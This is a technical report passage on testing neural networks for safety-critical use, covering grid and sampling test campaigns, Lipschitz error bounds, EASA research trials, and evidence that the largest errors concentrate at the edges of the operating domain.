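Verifiers cannot yet handle many of the networks that engineers want to use, and a proof about a network does not cover the sensors, data preparation and hardware around it. Engineers therefore also test. They run the system at chosen inputs, change those inputs slightly, and measure how far the output moves. Each comparison gives evidence about one pair of inputs, so the value of the tests depends on where the inputs lie and on what the engineers know about how the function behaves between them.

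### Running a campaign

The engineers first list the parameters of the domain and their ranges. The list should include any parameter that changes the correct answer or the sensor errors, even if the network does not receive it as an input. In the flight-envelope example, suppose the takeoff network's domain has two parameters, speed from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitude from 0 to 15,000 ft. Suppose also that the sensors can be wrong by 0.01 Mach and 50 ft. Steps of 0.02 Mach and 500 ft divide the domain into 20 × 30 = 600 cells. The engineers can drop any cell that lies entirely in the infeasible corner near Mach 0 and 15,000 ft.

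In each cell they test the centre and 20 random points, for a total of 12,600 points. They also test the 651 points where the grid lines cross, 100 of which lie on the edge of the rectangle. Random points almost never land exactly on an edge, so the edges and corners need separate test points. The sloping side of the domain also needs its own test points because the grid lines do not follow it.

At each point, the engineers run the network once with the exact input and four times with both sensors wrong by their full amounts, one run for each combination of error directions. That makes 66,255 runs, which a small network can finish in seconds. For each point, they record the local slope, which the training software can compute as a gradient, and the largest change in the output. They keep perturbed inputs that cross the edge of the domain wherever a real reading could cross it too.

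Plotting the steepest slope found in each cell gives a slope map. A steep band may be correct, because the target function may be steep there too, so it helps to compare the map with the same map for the target. The engineers also need a map of the output changes to check them against the tolerance.

When there are more than two parameters, each square of a two-parameter map has to summarise many cells, and it should show the worst value among them. If one cell has a slope of 100 and 999 others have a slope of 1, their average is 1.1, so a map of averages would hide the steep cell.

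### What a finite grid can prove

Let the error function be the network's output minus the correct output. Suppose tests at the cell centres find an error of at most e, and the error function has Lipschitz constant L for the maximum distance. In a cell of width h, no point is further than h/2 from the centre, so the error anywhere in the domain is at most

e + Lh/2.

If every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, L = 10, and the largest error in the tests is 0.1 below the limit, then Lh/2 can be at most 0.1. That makes h at most 0.02, so the engineers need 50 cells per axis, or 2,500 cells for two parameters and 312.5 million for five. A network that runs 10,000 times a second would finish the larger grid in about nine hours, but if each test needs a one-second simulation, the grid takes almost ten years. If 10 is the constant for Euclidean distance, the corners of a five-dimensional cell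 count as √5h/2 from its centre rather than h/2, and the grid needs 112 cells per axis, or 17.6 billion cells.

L has to cover both the network and the target function, because even a completely flat network can match the target at every tested point and still miss a peak between two of them. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner et al., 2025) derives the bound for networks that imitate model predictive control, a method that solves an optimisation problem at each step to choose the next command. Its L is the sum of the network's Lipschitz constant and the original controller's. Engineers can bound the network's constant by the methods described earlier, but Alsmeier and colleagues have to assume that the controller has one, because nonlinear predictive control does not guarantee it. For example, a controller that steers around an obstacle may switch abruptly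 from passing on the left to passing on the right.

Adding the Lipschitz constants of the network and the target gives a safe bound on how fast the error between them can change, but the bound is often loose. If both functions climb at a rate of 5 in the same direction, the sum is 10 although the error is constant. Two papers on controllers made of linear pieces, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) and *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022), compute the Lipschitz constant of the error directly by mixed-integer optimisation. They also compute the worst error exactly, as does *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022). Knowing the exact worst error makes the grid unnecessary, but the target must have a form that the optimiser can handle,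 which a flight simulator does not.

Testing stability requires no target function, only a proved Lipschitz constant L for the network. L alone limits how much the output can change, without any tests. The output of the rippled network described earlier climbs at up to 5,040 points per Mach, so for noise of 0.01 Mach this limit is about 50 points, which is useless against a tolerance of 1 point. Testing the network at the centre of each cell in a grid gives a much tighter limit. If the cells have width h, any two inputs within r of each other lie in cells whose centres are within r + h. Their outputs therefore differ by at most the largest output difference between such centres, plus Lh. With cells 0.00001 Mach wide, 40,000 tests would give a largest difference of about 0.90 points, and Lh adds 0.05. The total of 0.95 points would prove that the network meets its tolerance.

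### A railway certificate that rests on an estimate

All of this fails if L is too low. Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, applied the grid method to railway power supplies in which three to five substations feed the same overhead line. A short circuit pushes the substations' voltages out of step, and the question is how far apart they can be and still recover. They trained a network V as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. If V decreases everywhere the system can be except at the equilibrium, the system returns to the equilibrium.

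They computed the rate of change of V at every node of a mesh. If the rate at each node is below −Kh, where K is the rate's Lipschitz constant and h is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest node, then V must also decrease between the nodes. For systems with three, four and five substations, training and checking took 22, 295 and 2,361 seconds. An earlier method that uses an exact solver took 72 and 3,664 seconds for the two smaller systems and had not finished the largest after 13.5 hours.

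The method is faster because it gives up the proof. Liu and colleagues calculated K from the largest gradient of V at the mesh nodes and the steepness of the system's equations only at the equilibrium. Both are sampled values, so the true maximums may be higher.

The formula that combines them, K = L_V(1 + L_f), is also incomplete. The rate of change of V depends on V's gradient and on how fast the state moves, so K must allow for how quickly the gradient changes. If V = 0.1 sin(10x) and the state moves at a constant speed of 1, the formula gives K = 1, but V's rate of change is cos(10x), whose slope reaches 10.

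Nothing moves at the equilibrium, so the rate there is exactly zero. If K is correct, the rate at the nearest node, at most h away, cannot be below −Kh. The published check requires a rate below −Kh at every node, so if a mesh that covers the equilibrium passes, K must be too low. Six emulated faults ended in recovery, as the method predicted, but they test six paths and not the whole region. The method is a fast way to screen candidates, but certifying stability would require proved constants and a small excluded zone around the equilibrium.

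Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build a limit on the Lipschitz constant into each network layer and require the Lyapunov function V to decrease only outside a small ball around the equilibrium. They replace the uniform mesh with branch and bound, which uses small cells only where the condition holds or fails by a small margin. They also bound how fast the slope can change. If the function being checked is level at a cell's centre and its second derivative is at most 10 in every direction, a slack of 0.1 allows a cell 0.28 wide instead of 0.02. This gain disappears where the function is steep at the centre.

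### Samples, searches and extremes

With more than a few parameters, a fine grid is out of reach, and engineers have to choose a smaller set of tests. The sizes of the common designs differ enormously:

| Design | Tests for 5 parameters | Tests for 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair of extremes at least once | 6 | 8 |
| Boundary values, one parameter at a time | 21 | 81 |
| All combinations of extremes | 32 | 1,048,576 |
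| Random samples, for a failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| Grid with 50 cells per axis | 312.5 million | About 10³⁴ |

Random sampling is the only one of the smaller designs with a numerical guarantee. If a share p of inputs fail, the chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1%, this chance drops below 5% at N = 2,995, so 2,995 passes without a failure give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of inputs fail. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters. But a network that runs once a second and fails on 0.1% of its inputs would fail 3.6 times an hour on average. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion with the same confidence takes about three billion passes without a failure.

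The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the engineers sample the domain evenly, a failing region that fills 0.05% of it can go unnoticed even if aircraft spend 5% of their time there. With five parameters, only about three samples in a billion fall in a corner of the domain, within 1% of an extreme on every parameter. If each test adds random noise, the result covers random noise but not the worst perturbation.

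A common refinement, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are tests and places one test in each slice. With two parameters and 50 tests, it covers all 50 slices of each parameter but only 50 of the 2,500 combinations of slices.

Engineers use the gradient to search for the worst perturbation. The search starts from a random perturbation, moves it in the direction that increases the output change fastest, brings it back inside the permitted range if it has left, and repeats. Using the gradient matters most when there are many inputs. If 10,000 inputs have equal influence, the worst combination of errors moves the output about 100 times as far as typical random errors of the same size, compared with about 1.4 times as far for two inputs. The search can also vary the input being perturbed, to look for the worst case across a whole cell.

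A violation found by gradient search is conclusive once engineers reproduce it on the deployed version of the network. The search can miss violations, though, because it may stop at a local maximum or start where the gradient is zero. Rounding to low-precision numbers can also remove the gradient. Engineers can make the search more reliable by restarting it from many points, and can check it against a verifier on a sample of inputs, as in the Airbus loads-to-stress study.

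Boundary-value testing comes from conventional software, where mistakes often occur at limits, as when a programmer writes "less than" instead of "at most". It sets one parameter at a time to its minimum, just above its minimum, just below its maximum and at its maximum, while keeping the others at ordinary values. It therefore misses failures that occur only when two parameters are at extremes together. Testing every combination of extremes finds those failures. It would also find the highest and lowest outputs if the output always rose or always fell as each parameter increased, but a network's output need not behave this way, and its worst point may lie in the middle of a face of the domain or in the interior.

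For 20 parameters, eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of extreme values for any two parameters, but they can miss a failure that occurs only when three parameters are at particular extremes. All these designs assume that the domain is a box, so a domain with sloping sides also needs test points along its actual boundary.

### Counting the cells that tests have reached

EASA does not define how completely tests must cover the operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes a procedure for measuring coverage. Engineers merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and work out which parameters depend on each other. They then remove impossible or harmless combinations and divide the rest into cells. Coverage is the share of these cells with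 at least one executed test, and it must reach 100%. The software lists the untested cells so that engineers can write scenarios for them.

Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its parameters are the altitude difference between the two aircraft, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. Dividing the parameter ranges gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Keeping the other aircraft in level flight and merging the nine previous advisories into one leaves 192,000 cells. Two further rules, based on how the aircraft move, cut this to 76,416.

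The researchers then counted the cells reached by data from their earlier simulations. The 1.97 million rows fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, but only 2,001 of those were among the 76,416 cells used to measure coverage, which put coverage at 2.62%. They had not designed those simulations for coverage, but the result is a good reason not to judge a test campaign by its number of tests.

Contrary to the paper's claim, the reductions discard some safety-relevant combinations. One rule removes every encounter in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, even if they will still pass too close. For example, aircraft that are 50 ft apart vertically and separating at 100 ft per minute will be only 67 ft apart when they pass 10 seconds later, which is within the paper's 100 ft threshold for a near collision. The rule also removes encounters that are safe unless the network wrongly orders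 a climb towards the other aircraft, which is an error that a test campaign should look for.

The largest reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000, comes from leaving out parts of the domain. If a VerticalCAS implementation uses the previous advisory to choose its network, as ACAS Xu does, testing a cell after only one advisory leaves the networks for the other eight untested in that cell. Testing all 76,416 cells would therefore not cover the whole domain.

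Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that one test in a cell shows only that someone has tested there, not that the network behaves correctly. That conclusion would also need a proved L, which would let one accurate result per cell limit the error everywhere. Because a test may fall anywhere in its cell, the furthest point can be a full cell width away, and the bound becomes e + Lh. Keeping the original bound takes twice as many cells per axis, or 32 times as many in total for five parameters. The count also treats a cell at the edge of the domain as covered when its only test lies well inside the edge, so edge and corner cases should have separate entries in the list.

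### What EASA's research project found

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports the broadest set of trials of EASA's stability and robustness objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the trials for EASA over two years. They applied verifiers and ordinary tests to images, heartbeats, speech and collision avoidance.

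Their most detailed stability experiment used a small network that looks for craters in 32 × 32 grey images, to help a spacecraft choose where to land. A verifier tried to prove that the label would stay the same under several kinds of noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 255:

| Noise | Images proved stable |
|---|---|
| Every pixel, up to 1 level | 1,212 of 1,312 (92%) |
| Every pixel, up to 2 levels | 157 of 1,312 (12%) |
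| Radiation streak, up to 15 levels | 1,225 of 1,228 (99.8%) |
| Radiation streak, up to 255 levels | 618 of 1,228 (50%) |
| Lens halo, up to 1 level | 1,027 of 1,228 (84%) |
| Lens halo, up to 10 levels | 410 of 1,228 (33%) |

The drop from 92% to 12% does not show that the network became unstable, because the verifier's bounds also loosen as the noise grows. With a faster and looser kind of bound, the figures were 86% and 5%. Searching for damaging perturbations of the unproved images would have helped separate the two causes. Noise modelled on real camera defects gave more useful results, because a streak affects few pixels and the verifier could let those pixels range from black to white. However, the proofs cover streaks only in the chosen pixels, while the stated domain allows any number of streaks anywhere in the image.

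Under the strongest streaks, the verifier proved 68% of images stable in one class and 25% in the other. The MLEAP Consortium concludes that the network had not learned one class adequately. A related experiment suggests that dividing the images by class is too coarse. When the researchers removed about 10% of the training images, accuracy fell sharply, and it recovered when they removed slightly more. The craters removed first were mostly seen from directly above, and those removed next at about 30 degrees. Viewing angle is a parameter of the operating domain and ranges from 20 to 90 degrees, but the stability results are not broken down by angle, so they cannot show whether the network is less stable near either limit.

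The heartbeat network sorted recordings into five classes. At the stronger of two noise levels, more than two thirds of the recordings in one class became unstable. Some of the unstable recordings were mislabeled, so a stability test can also expose errors in the data.

To detect aircraft damage, the researchers used YOLOv5, a network with more than 21 million trained parameters. They analysed 48 photographs containing 105 marked objects, of which the network classified 61 correctly. Changing pixels in and around each detection by one level left every detection stable, including the wrong ones. Larger changes gave no meaningful result because the bounds were too loose. Each analysis took about 30 minutes. In ordinary tests on 522 images, blur and brightness changes severely reduced the detector's accuracy.

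The speech trials combined two difficult conditions, an unfamiliar accent and fast speech. On three accents, the network's average word error rate was already between 0.88 and 0.91 at normal speed, against a target of 0.10. Speeding up the recordings raised it a little further, but because the network had already failed on the accents alone, these trials show little about how the two conditions interact.

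On ACAS Xu, the researchers ran an exact verifier on the ten standard properties and found violations of three. The networks are piecewise linear, and the pieces can be steep, which weakens the consortium's argument that they meet the stability objective almost automatically because they are linear. Edge and corner cases still need testing because the ten properties do not cover the whole domain. The consortium is right that these cases need no special tests once the whole domain is proved safe.

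## Why the edge of the operating domain is usually the hardest region

Engineers generally expect a network to perform worst at the edge of its operating domain, and EASA's stability objective includes edge and corner cases among the inputs to test. Whether that expectation is right depends partly on if "worst" means the largest error or the steepest slope. For example, if the correct control setting climbs quickly just below Mach 0.4 but the network's output levels off there, the network has a shallow slope but gives the wrong setting. Most published measurements are of error.

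Several mechanisms could make the edge hard. Training data lie on only one side of it, so they constrain the fitted function less there. The target function may also become harder to fit near the edge. Perturbations can push readings into conditions for which nobody has specified a correct answer. And when a domain has many parameters, most of its points lie near some edge. The appropriate remedy depends on which mechanism is responsible.

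### Data on one side only

Suppose engineers take n noisy measurements, spread evenly over an input x from −1 to 1, and fit a straight line by least squares. If they repeated this with fresh noise, they would get a slightly different line each time. The variance of the line's height at x is

(σ²/n) × (1 + 3x²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the line's average height. The 3x² comes from uncertainty about its tilt, which moves the ends and leaves the centre where it was. The variance is therefore four times larger at the ends than at the centre, and the typical error is twice as large.

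The variance of a fitted curve is more uneven across the range when the curve is more flexible. For a polynomial of degree p, the variance is (p + 1)²σ²/n at the ends and averages (p + 1)σ²/n over the whole range. At degree 10, the multipliers of σ²/n are 121 at the ends, 11 on average and 7.3 at the centre. The variance at a corner of the domain also grows with the number of inputs. For a linear fit with five independent inputs, the multiplier is 1 at the centre of the domain, 4 in the middle of a face and 16 at a corner, even if the target is equally simple everywhere.

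Methods that average nearby examples are also biased at the edge. Suppose the correct control setting rises steadily by 150 points per Mach, and the method estimates it at each speed by averaging all the examples within 0.02 Mach. In the interior, the errors from slower and faster examples cancel out. At the Mach 0.4 edge, all the examples are slower, with an average speed of Mach 0.39, so the estimate is 1.5 points too low. Collecting more examples in the same range does not reduce this error. Fitting a straight line to the examples in the window removes it, but the estimate at the edge then has eight times the variance of an interior average, because it uses half as many examples and is taken at the end of the line.

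A neural network is neither a polynomial nor a local average, so these calculations only suggest what to expect. A more direct test is to train a network on data from beyond the edge and see whether its errors at the edge go away.

### Training past the edge

Mulle, Kang and Gong (2026) ran this test in *HiPreNets*, using a method that trains a series of small networks, each on the errors the previous ones left, and adds up their outputs. They tried it on five physics formulas, with a million noise-free samples of each for training and another million for checking. They recorded the root-mean-square (RMS) error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight, and the largest error at any checked point.

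The largest errors were usually on or near the boundary of the input region. For the formula a(1/b − 1), the largest error was near the same stretch of boundary in all five fresh sets of a million points. For another formula, the largest error alternated between two corners.

The error peaks at the edge of the domain are very narrow. In one run on a(1/b − 1), the largest error was 774 times the RMS error. In another, the largest error on one set of a million points was nine times that on a second set drawn the same way, and a single point supplied about 88% of the total squared error in the worse set. Random sampling can therefore easily miss most of an edge peak.

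Mulle and colleagues then trained on a wider region than they tested. This table gives the errors for a(1/b − 1), in billionths:

| Region tested (a and b) | Region trained on | RMS error | Largest error | Largest ÷ RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 4.9 | 1.1 to 4.9 | 352 | 112,100 | 318 |
| 1.1 to 4.9 | 1 to 5 | 61 | 2,569 | 42 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0.19 | 106 | 561 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 27 | 128 | 5 |

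Widening the training region from 1.1–4.9 to 1–5 cut the largest error by a factor of 44 and the RMS error by a factor of 6, even though about 10% fewer training points fell inside the tested region.

Unlike the first network, the second had data on both sides of the edge. Both runs tested the same region, with the same correct answers, including at b = 1.1. The formula is steepest where b is small, which may make it harder to fit there, but that cannot explain the improvement between runs. This is the best direct evidence that one-sided data cause large edge errors.

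Concentrating the training data on the difficult parts of the original region worked less well. In one variant, Mulle and colleagues drew training points in proportion to the current error, which favours the boundary. With the ordinary squared-error loss, this reduced the largest error on three of the five formulas and raised it on the other two, by 56% for a(1/b − 1). Mulle and colleagues count four successes, but their published figures show only three. In another variant, an extra network corrected the area around the peak. It cut the largest error by 93% on the data used to build it, but by only 11% on new data. Training it on 50,000 fresh samples from that area increased the reduction on new data to 58%.

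Widening the training range too far reduces accuracy. In the last two rows of the table, training on 1–5 for use on 2–4 made the RMS error 145 times worse. Mulle and colleagues explain that the same number of samples and the same network had to cover a larger region. Of the two, the network's capacity was more likely the limit, since much of it went to fitting the region near b = 1, where the formula curves up to ten times as sharply as anywhere between 2 and 4. Only a quarter of the training points fell between 2 and 4, but 250,000 exact samples are plenty for a smooth formula with two inputs.

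Even in this case, widening removed the edge peak. The ratio of the largest error to the RMS error fell from 561 to 5. The largest error itself rose by 21%, but that increase means little when results from two test sets can differ by a factor of nine.

The widening experiment covers one formula and small networks, so the factor of 44 will not carry over to other problems. It also used exact data, so noise cannot have caused the peak. Something else must let the fitted function drift when there are no data beyond the edge.

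### What holds the fitted function in place

A polynomial whose values are bounded on an interval can be much steeper at the ends than at the centre. Suppose a polynomial of degree n stays between −1 and 1 for every x from −1 to 1. Bernstein's inequality limits its slope at x to n/√(1 − x²) between the ends, and Markov's inequality limits it to n² everywhere, including the ends. At degree 10, the slope is at most 10 at the centre but can reach 100 at the ends.

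Runge's phenomenon is the corresponding effect on error. A degree-10 polynomial fitted through 11 evenly spaced, exact values of 1/(1 + 25x²) from x = −1 to x = 1 is wrong by at most about 0.12 between −0.5 and 0.5. Near x = ±0.94, where the correct value is 0.04, it is wrong by 1.9. Adding more points at even spacing makes the error near the ends worse, while placing the points more densely towards the ends fixes this.

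None of these results applies to neural networks. A ReLU network's slope need not be largest at the edge of the domain. Three ReLU neurons can produce a narrow spike anywhere in the domain, and moving the spike from the centre to the edge changes only their biases, so the network can be just as steep in either place.

Training places a ReLU network's kinks where they help fit the examples. Outside the data there is nothing to fit, so the last linear piece continues. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, beyond the training range, the output of a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent quickly becomes linear along any straight line from the origin.

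Take the target x², with training data from −3 to 3, and suppose the last piece runs from x = 2.5 to x = 3 and is exact at both ends. Its slope is 5.5, and its largest error inside the data is 0.0625. At a distance d past the edge, its error is d² + 0.5d:

| Input x | Correct output | Network's output | Error | Target's slope | Network's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 5.5 |
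| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.55 | 0.06 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 36 | 25.5 | 10.5 | 12 | 5.5 |

A tenth of a unit past the edge, the error is no larger than it was inside the data. It becomes serious only further out. The network's slope never rises, so the network would pass a stability test at x = 6 even though its output there is 10.5 too low.

Networks with other activation functions give different wrong answers. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on this same target and range. With sigmoid neurons, which level off in both directions, the output flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, levels off in only one direction. The GELU network's output kept growing on both sides because some of its neurons leveled off to the left and others to the right. But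 it grew only linearly, and at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 when the correct answer was 40,000.

Rocha and colleagues also note that a ReLU network can extrapolate |x| almost perfectly if the data include the kink at zero, because the target continues along the network's last linear piece. The network fails to extrapolate a target with fifty kinks when the data show only three. They also cite work by Kang and colleagues on networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. As inputs become less familiar, the outputs of these networks tend to drift towards a constant that is roughly the best single guess for the training data. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous in some respects, since a plausible middling answer attracts less suspicion than a huge one.

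The Lipschitz bound on errors between test points also holds past the edge of the domain. If the error at the edge is e, the error at a distance d outside is at most e + (L₁ + L₂)d, where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the network and the target. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) proves that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous target without being less regular than the target, and uses this to limit how much the error can grow outside the unit cube. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but ordinary training may not find it. The bound also requires some knowledge of how the target behaves outside the domain.

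Training a network to satisfy a known equation at chosen points does not ensure that it extrapolates well. In the experiments of *On the Generalization of PINNs outside the training domain* (2023), these physics-informed networks followed the true solution only a short way past the training region. Beyond that, their predictions became unreliable and varied from one trained network to the next. The paper recommends trusting extrapolated predictions only right next to the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

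In *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, Shikhman (2026) trained neural operators, which are networks that take whole functions as inputs, to solve the Poisson equation on a square. One input was the set of boundary values fixed along two sides of the square. One operator's relative error was 0.078 on boundary values like those it was trained on and 0.489 on values with a different average and spread. A second operator, trained on the other kind of values, had an error of 0.102 on those and 0.601 on the first kind. When Shikhman shifted the average gradually, the error grew smoothly in both directions.

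Adding a constant to the values along those two sides adds the same constant to the whole solution, so the correct continuation is exactly linear, but the operator did not learn even this simple relationship. Shikhman argues that this happens because training penalises errors only on the conditions it includes. Many functions fit those conditions equally well, and nothing in training favours the one that is also right elsewhere. He used one random seed and one architecture, so the size of the errors is less certain than the explanation.

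### Where the target itself gets harder

Engineers often set operating limits where the physics changes. An aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which its wing meets the air, has a maximum because the wing stalls beyond it. Lift rises almost linearly with this angle over most of the range, but near the stall it levels off and then falls.

A piecewise-linear curve with pieces of width h misses a curved target by up to about h²/8 times the target's curvature. Suppose the pieces are 1 degree wide and, at the stall, the slope of the lift coefficient changes from +0.1 to −0.1 per degree over 2 degrees. The curvature there is 0.1 per square degree, so the error can reach 0.0125, while the error on the straight part is close to zero. Data from beyond the stall would help determine the curve, but the bend would still be harder to fit than the straight part.

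Some limits don't coincide with a change in the physics. In the takeoff example, Mach 0.4 and 15,000 ft limit where the component operates, but the air behaves much the same on either side of them.

The effect of the target is easiest to see when one network has several parameters. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) describes a network that predicts the concentration of a chemical in a reactor from five operating parameters. The researchers took one parameter at a time past its upper limit, with samples spread over a further distance of up to twice its training range, and kept the others in range. The average error rose by these factors:

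| Parameter taken past its limit | Increase in average error |
|---|---|
| Overpotential (the voltage driving the reaction) | 27.7 times |
| Flow velocity | 2.34 times |
| Diffusivity | 2.34 times |
| Inlet concentration | 1.31 times |
| Temperature | 1.16 times |

Overpotential appears in an exponent, so with the paper's constants at 300 K, each additional 0.1 V multiplies the exponential term by about 7. A fitted network is very unlikely to reproduce such rapid growth.

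The increase for temperature is small because temperature enters the reaction formula only through the ratio of overpotential to temperature. Raising the temperature above its limit lowers this ratio and keeps it within the range the network had already learned. The network was therefore still interpolating in the quantity that drives the reaction, even though it was extrapolating in temperature.

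A target can also become easier to predict at the edge of the domain. Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, trained four networks to predict the shape of a flexible robot arm bent by tendons. The inputs included the arm's length, thickness and material stiffness, and the tension on each tendon. They then tested the networks with every parameter raised past the upper end of its training range at the same time. Accuracy rose from about 90% inside the training range to as much as 97% at 0–5% past it. Further out, the errors grew, rapidly for most of the networks.

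Frieden and colleagues found that the larger parameter values can make the arm stiffer, so it moves less and its shape is easier to predict. The bending stiffness of a round rod is proportional to the material's stiffness times the fourth power of the radius, so an arm at the top of both ranges is about 240 times as stiff as one at the bottom. The study did not test values below the lower limits, where the arm is floppiest and the result could well be the opposite. The 90% figure also appears to be an average over the whole range, so a comparison with arms just inside the upper limits would better show the effect of exceeding them.

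How steep a network is at a given input depends more on the function it is trained to fit than on how close the input is to the edge of the operating domain. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) maps the local Lipschitz constant of a small ReLU classifier whose two inputs run from −5 to 5. The constant is highest near the decision boundary, so an engineer who checks only the limits of the input range could miss the steepest region.

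### Readings that cross the limit

When an aircraft flies exactly at the Mach 0.40 limit and its sensor errors are equally likely in either direction, half of the readings lie past the limit. A network whose training data stop at the limit has to extrapolate for those readings.

*Golem* (2021) measures this effect in its algorithm, which helps chemists choose experimental conditions that still work if the settings drift slightly. The algorithm fits a model to the results so far and averages the model's predictions over the likely drift. Near the edge of the permitted conditions, part of that average covers conditions without any data. The estimates there stayed biased even with 10,000 evenly spaced data points inside the domain. On six of eight test surfaces, the error fell significantly with distance from the edge.

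The model in that test was a regression tree, whose predictions are constant beyond the last data point. If the correct setting rises by 150 points per Mach and the sensor error is spread evenly over ±0.01 Mach, a model that goes flat at 0.40 returns an average about 0.4 points too low. A ReLU network that continues the slope avoids most of this error. Crossing the limit is therefore a minor cause of error when sensor noise is small compared with the scale on which the target bends. It matters more when the noise is large, when the target changes sharply just outside the limit, or when the data preparation treats out-of-range readings differently.

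Unlike stability tests, error tests past the limit require known correct answers. For a reading of Mach 0.405, someone has to decide whether the output should suit the reading or the true speed before a tester can judge whether it is right.

### Faces, corners and the shape of real data

If every parameter runs from 0 to 1 and its values are spread evenly and independently, the chance that a point is at least 0.05 away from both limits of one parameter is 0.9. For d parameters it is 0.9 to the power d, so the share of the domain near at least one face is 1 − 0.9^d:

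| Parameters | Within 0.05 of at least one face | Corners | Within 0.05 of a limit on every parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 32 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50 | 99.5% | About 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |

Geometry determines how many points the other causes affect, but it does not make any individual point harder. With ten parameters, a typical point lies near a face of the domain, so an ordinary test set already measures performance there. It barely covers the corners, because the share of evenly spread data near them shrinks to almost nothing as parameters are added, even though each new parameter doubles the number of corners.

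The reactor network shows both effects. When one of its five parameters was forced to within 10% of a limit, the average error was only 1.23 times that of evenly spread samples. This small ratio is not very reassuring, because about two thirds of the evenly spread samples also lie that close to at least one limit. When all five parameters were forced close to their limits, the error was 3.15 times as large. Only about one evenly spread sample in 3,000 has all five parameters that close to their limits.

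The corner test also mixes the effect of being near a corner with the difficulty of the target. If it samples both ends of each range equally, about half of its samples fall in the top 10% of the overpotential range, compared with a tenth of evenly spread samples. Some of the increase probably comes from the exponential and would appear at high overpotential whatever the values of the other parameters.

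Real data rarely cover the whole operating domain. Aircraft spend little time at their limits, so recorded data are sparse near the edge as well as absent beyond it. Linked parameters also leave gaps in the interior. If an aircraft flies fast only at high altitude, a low altitude and a high speed can each be well inside their own ranges while the combination is far from any training example.

Large errors may depend more on whether the correct output is outside the training range than on whether the input is. *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026) tested networks that predict temperatures in a heated plate from four random parameters. Inputs outside the convex hull of the training data did not necessarily produce large errors. The largest errors occurred where the correct temperature exceeded every temperature in the training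 data. In one case the correct peak was 783 K, about 17 K above the highest training temperature, but the network's prediction was only 5.7 K above that maximum.

With one type of heat source, the largest test error of the physics-informed network fell from 61 K with 100 training samples to 10 K with 300, and then stopped falling. With a more variable heat source and 200 training samples, giving extra weight to the extreme samples cut the largest training error from 16 K to 7 K but raised the largest test error from 77 K to 97 K. As in Mulle's experiments, giving more weight to existing examples near the limit was a poor substitute for having examples beyond it.

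### Typical errors and worst errors

Other measurements of error across a domain seem to conflict. *On the application of Physically-Guided Neural Networks with Internal Variables* (2020) varied the two boundary values of a diffusion problem and found that the highest errors were always close to the limits of the training range. It attributes this to overfitting. *Domain decomposition of large neural network surrogate models* (2026) similarly found that, along the line where two networks join, errors in the predicted spread of displacements were larger near the ends. It attributes this to points at the edge having fewer constraints around them. However, this is the edge of a physical object, not the limit of an operating parameter.

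However, *Gravity-Informed Neural Networks for Post-Newtonian Binary Dynamics* (2026) tested a network on 100,000 two-body orbits spread evenly over a four-parameter box. The median error changed by only about 11% between the orbits nearest to a training example and those farthest from one, and it rose only mildly towards the edges of the box. In *A differentiable machine learning small-angle X-ray scattering analysis framework* (2026), a network that simulates X-ray measurements of tiny particles of fat had about the same median error across the whole range of most parameters.

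These results are compatible because a narrow peak at the edge, affecting say 1% of the test points in a band, hardly moves the band's median, however high the peak is. The HiPreNets errors fit this pattern, since they were tiny on average but hundreds of times larger in a few places on the boundary. The edge seems to raise the typical error modestly and the worst error by much more. The worst error may not matter to a scientist who averages thousands of simulated measurements, but it matters to an applicant who has to guarantee a maximum error.

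Weather forecasting shows how the choice of test cases can create an apparent edge effect. Zhang and colleagues found that AI forecasts of record-breaking weather were too mild, and that the errors were larger when records were broken by more. They concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that an ideal forecast of the average outcome would show the same pattern if testers selected cases by their outcomes.

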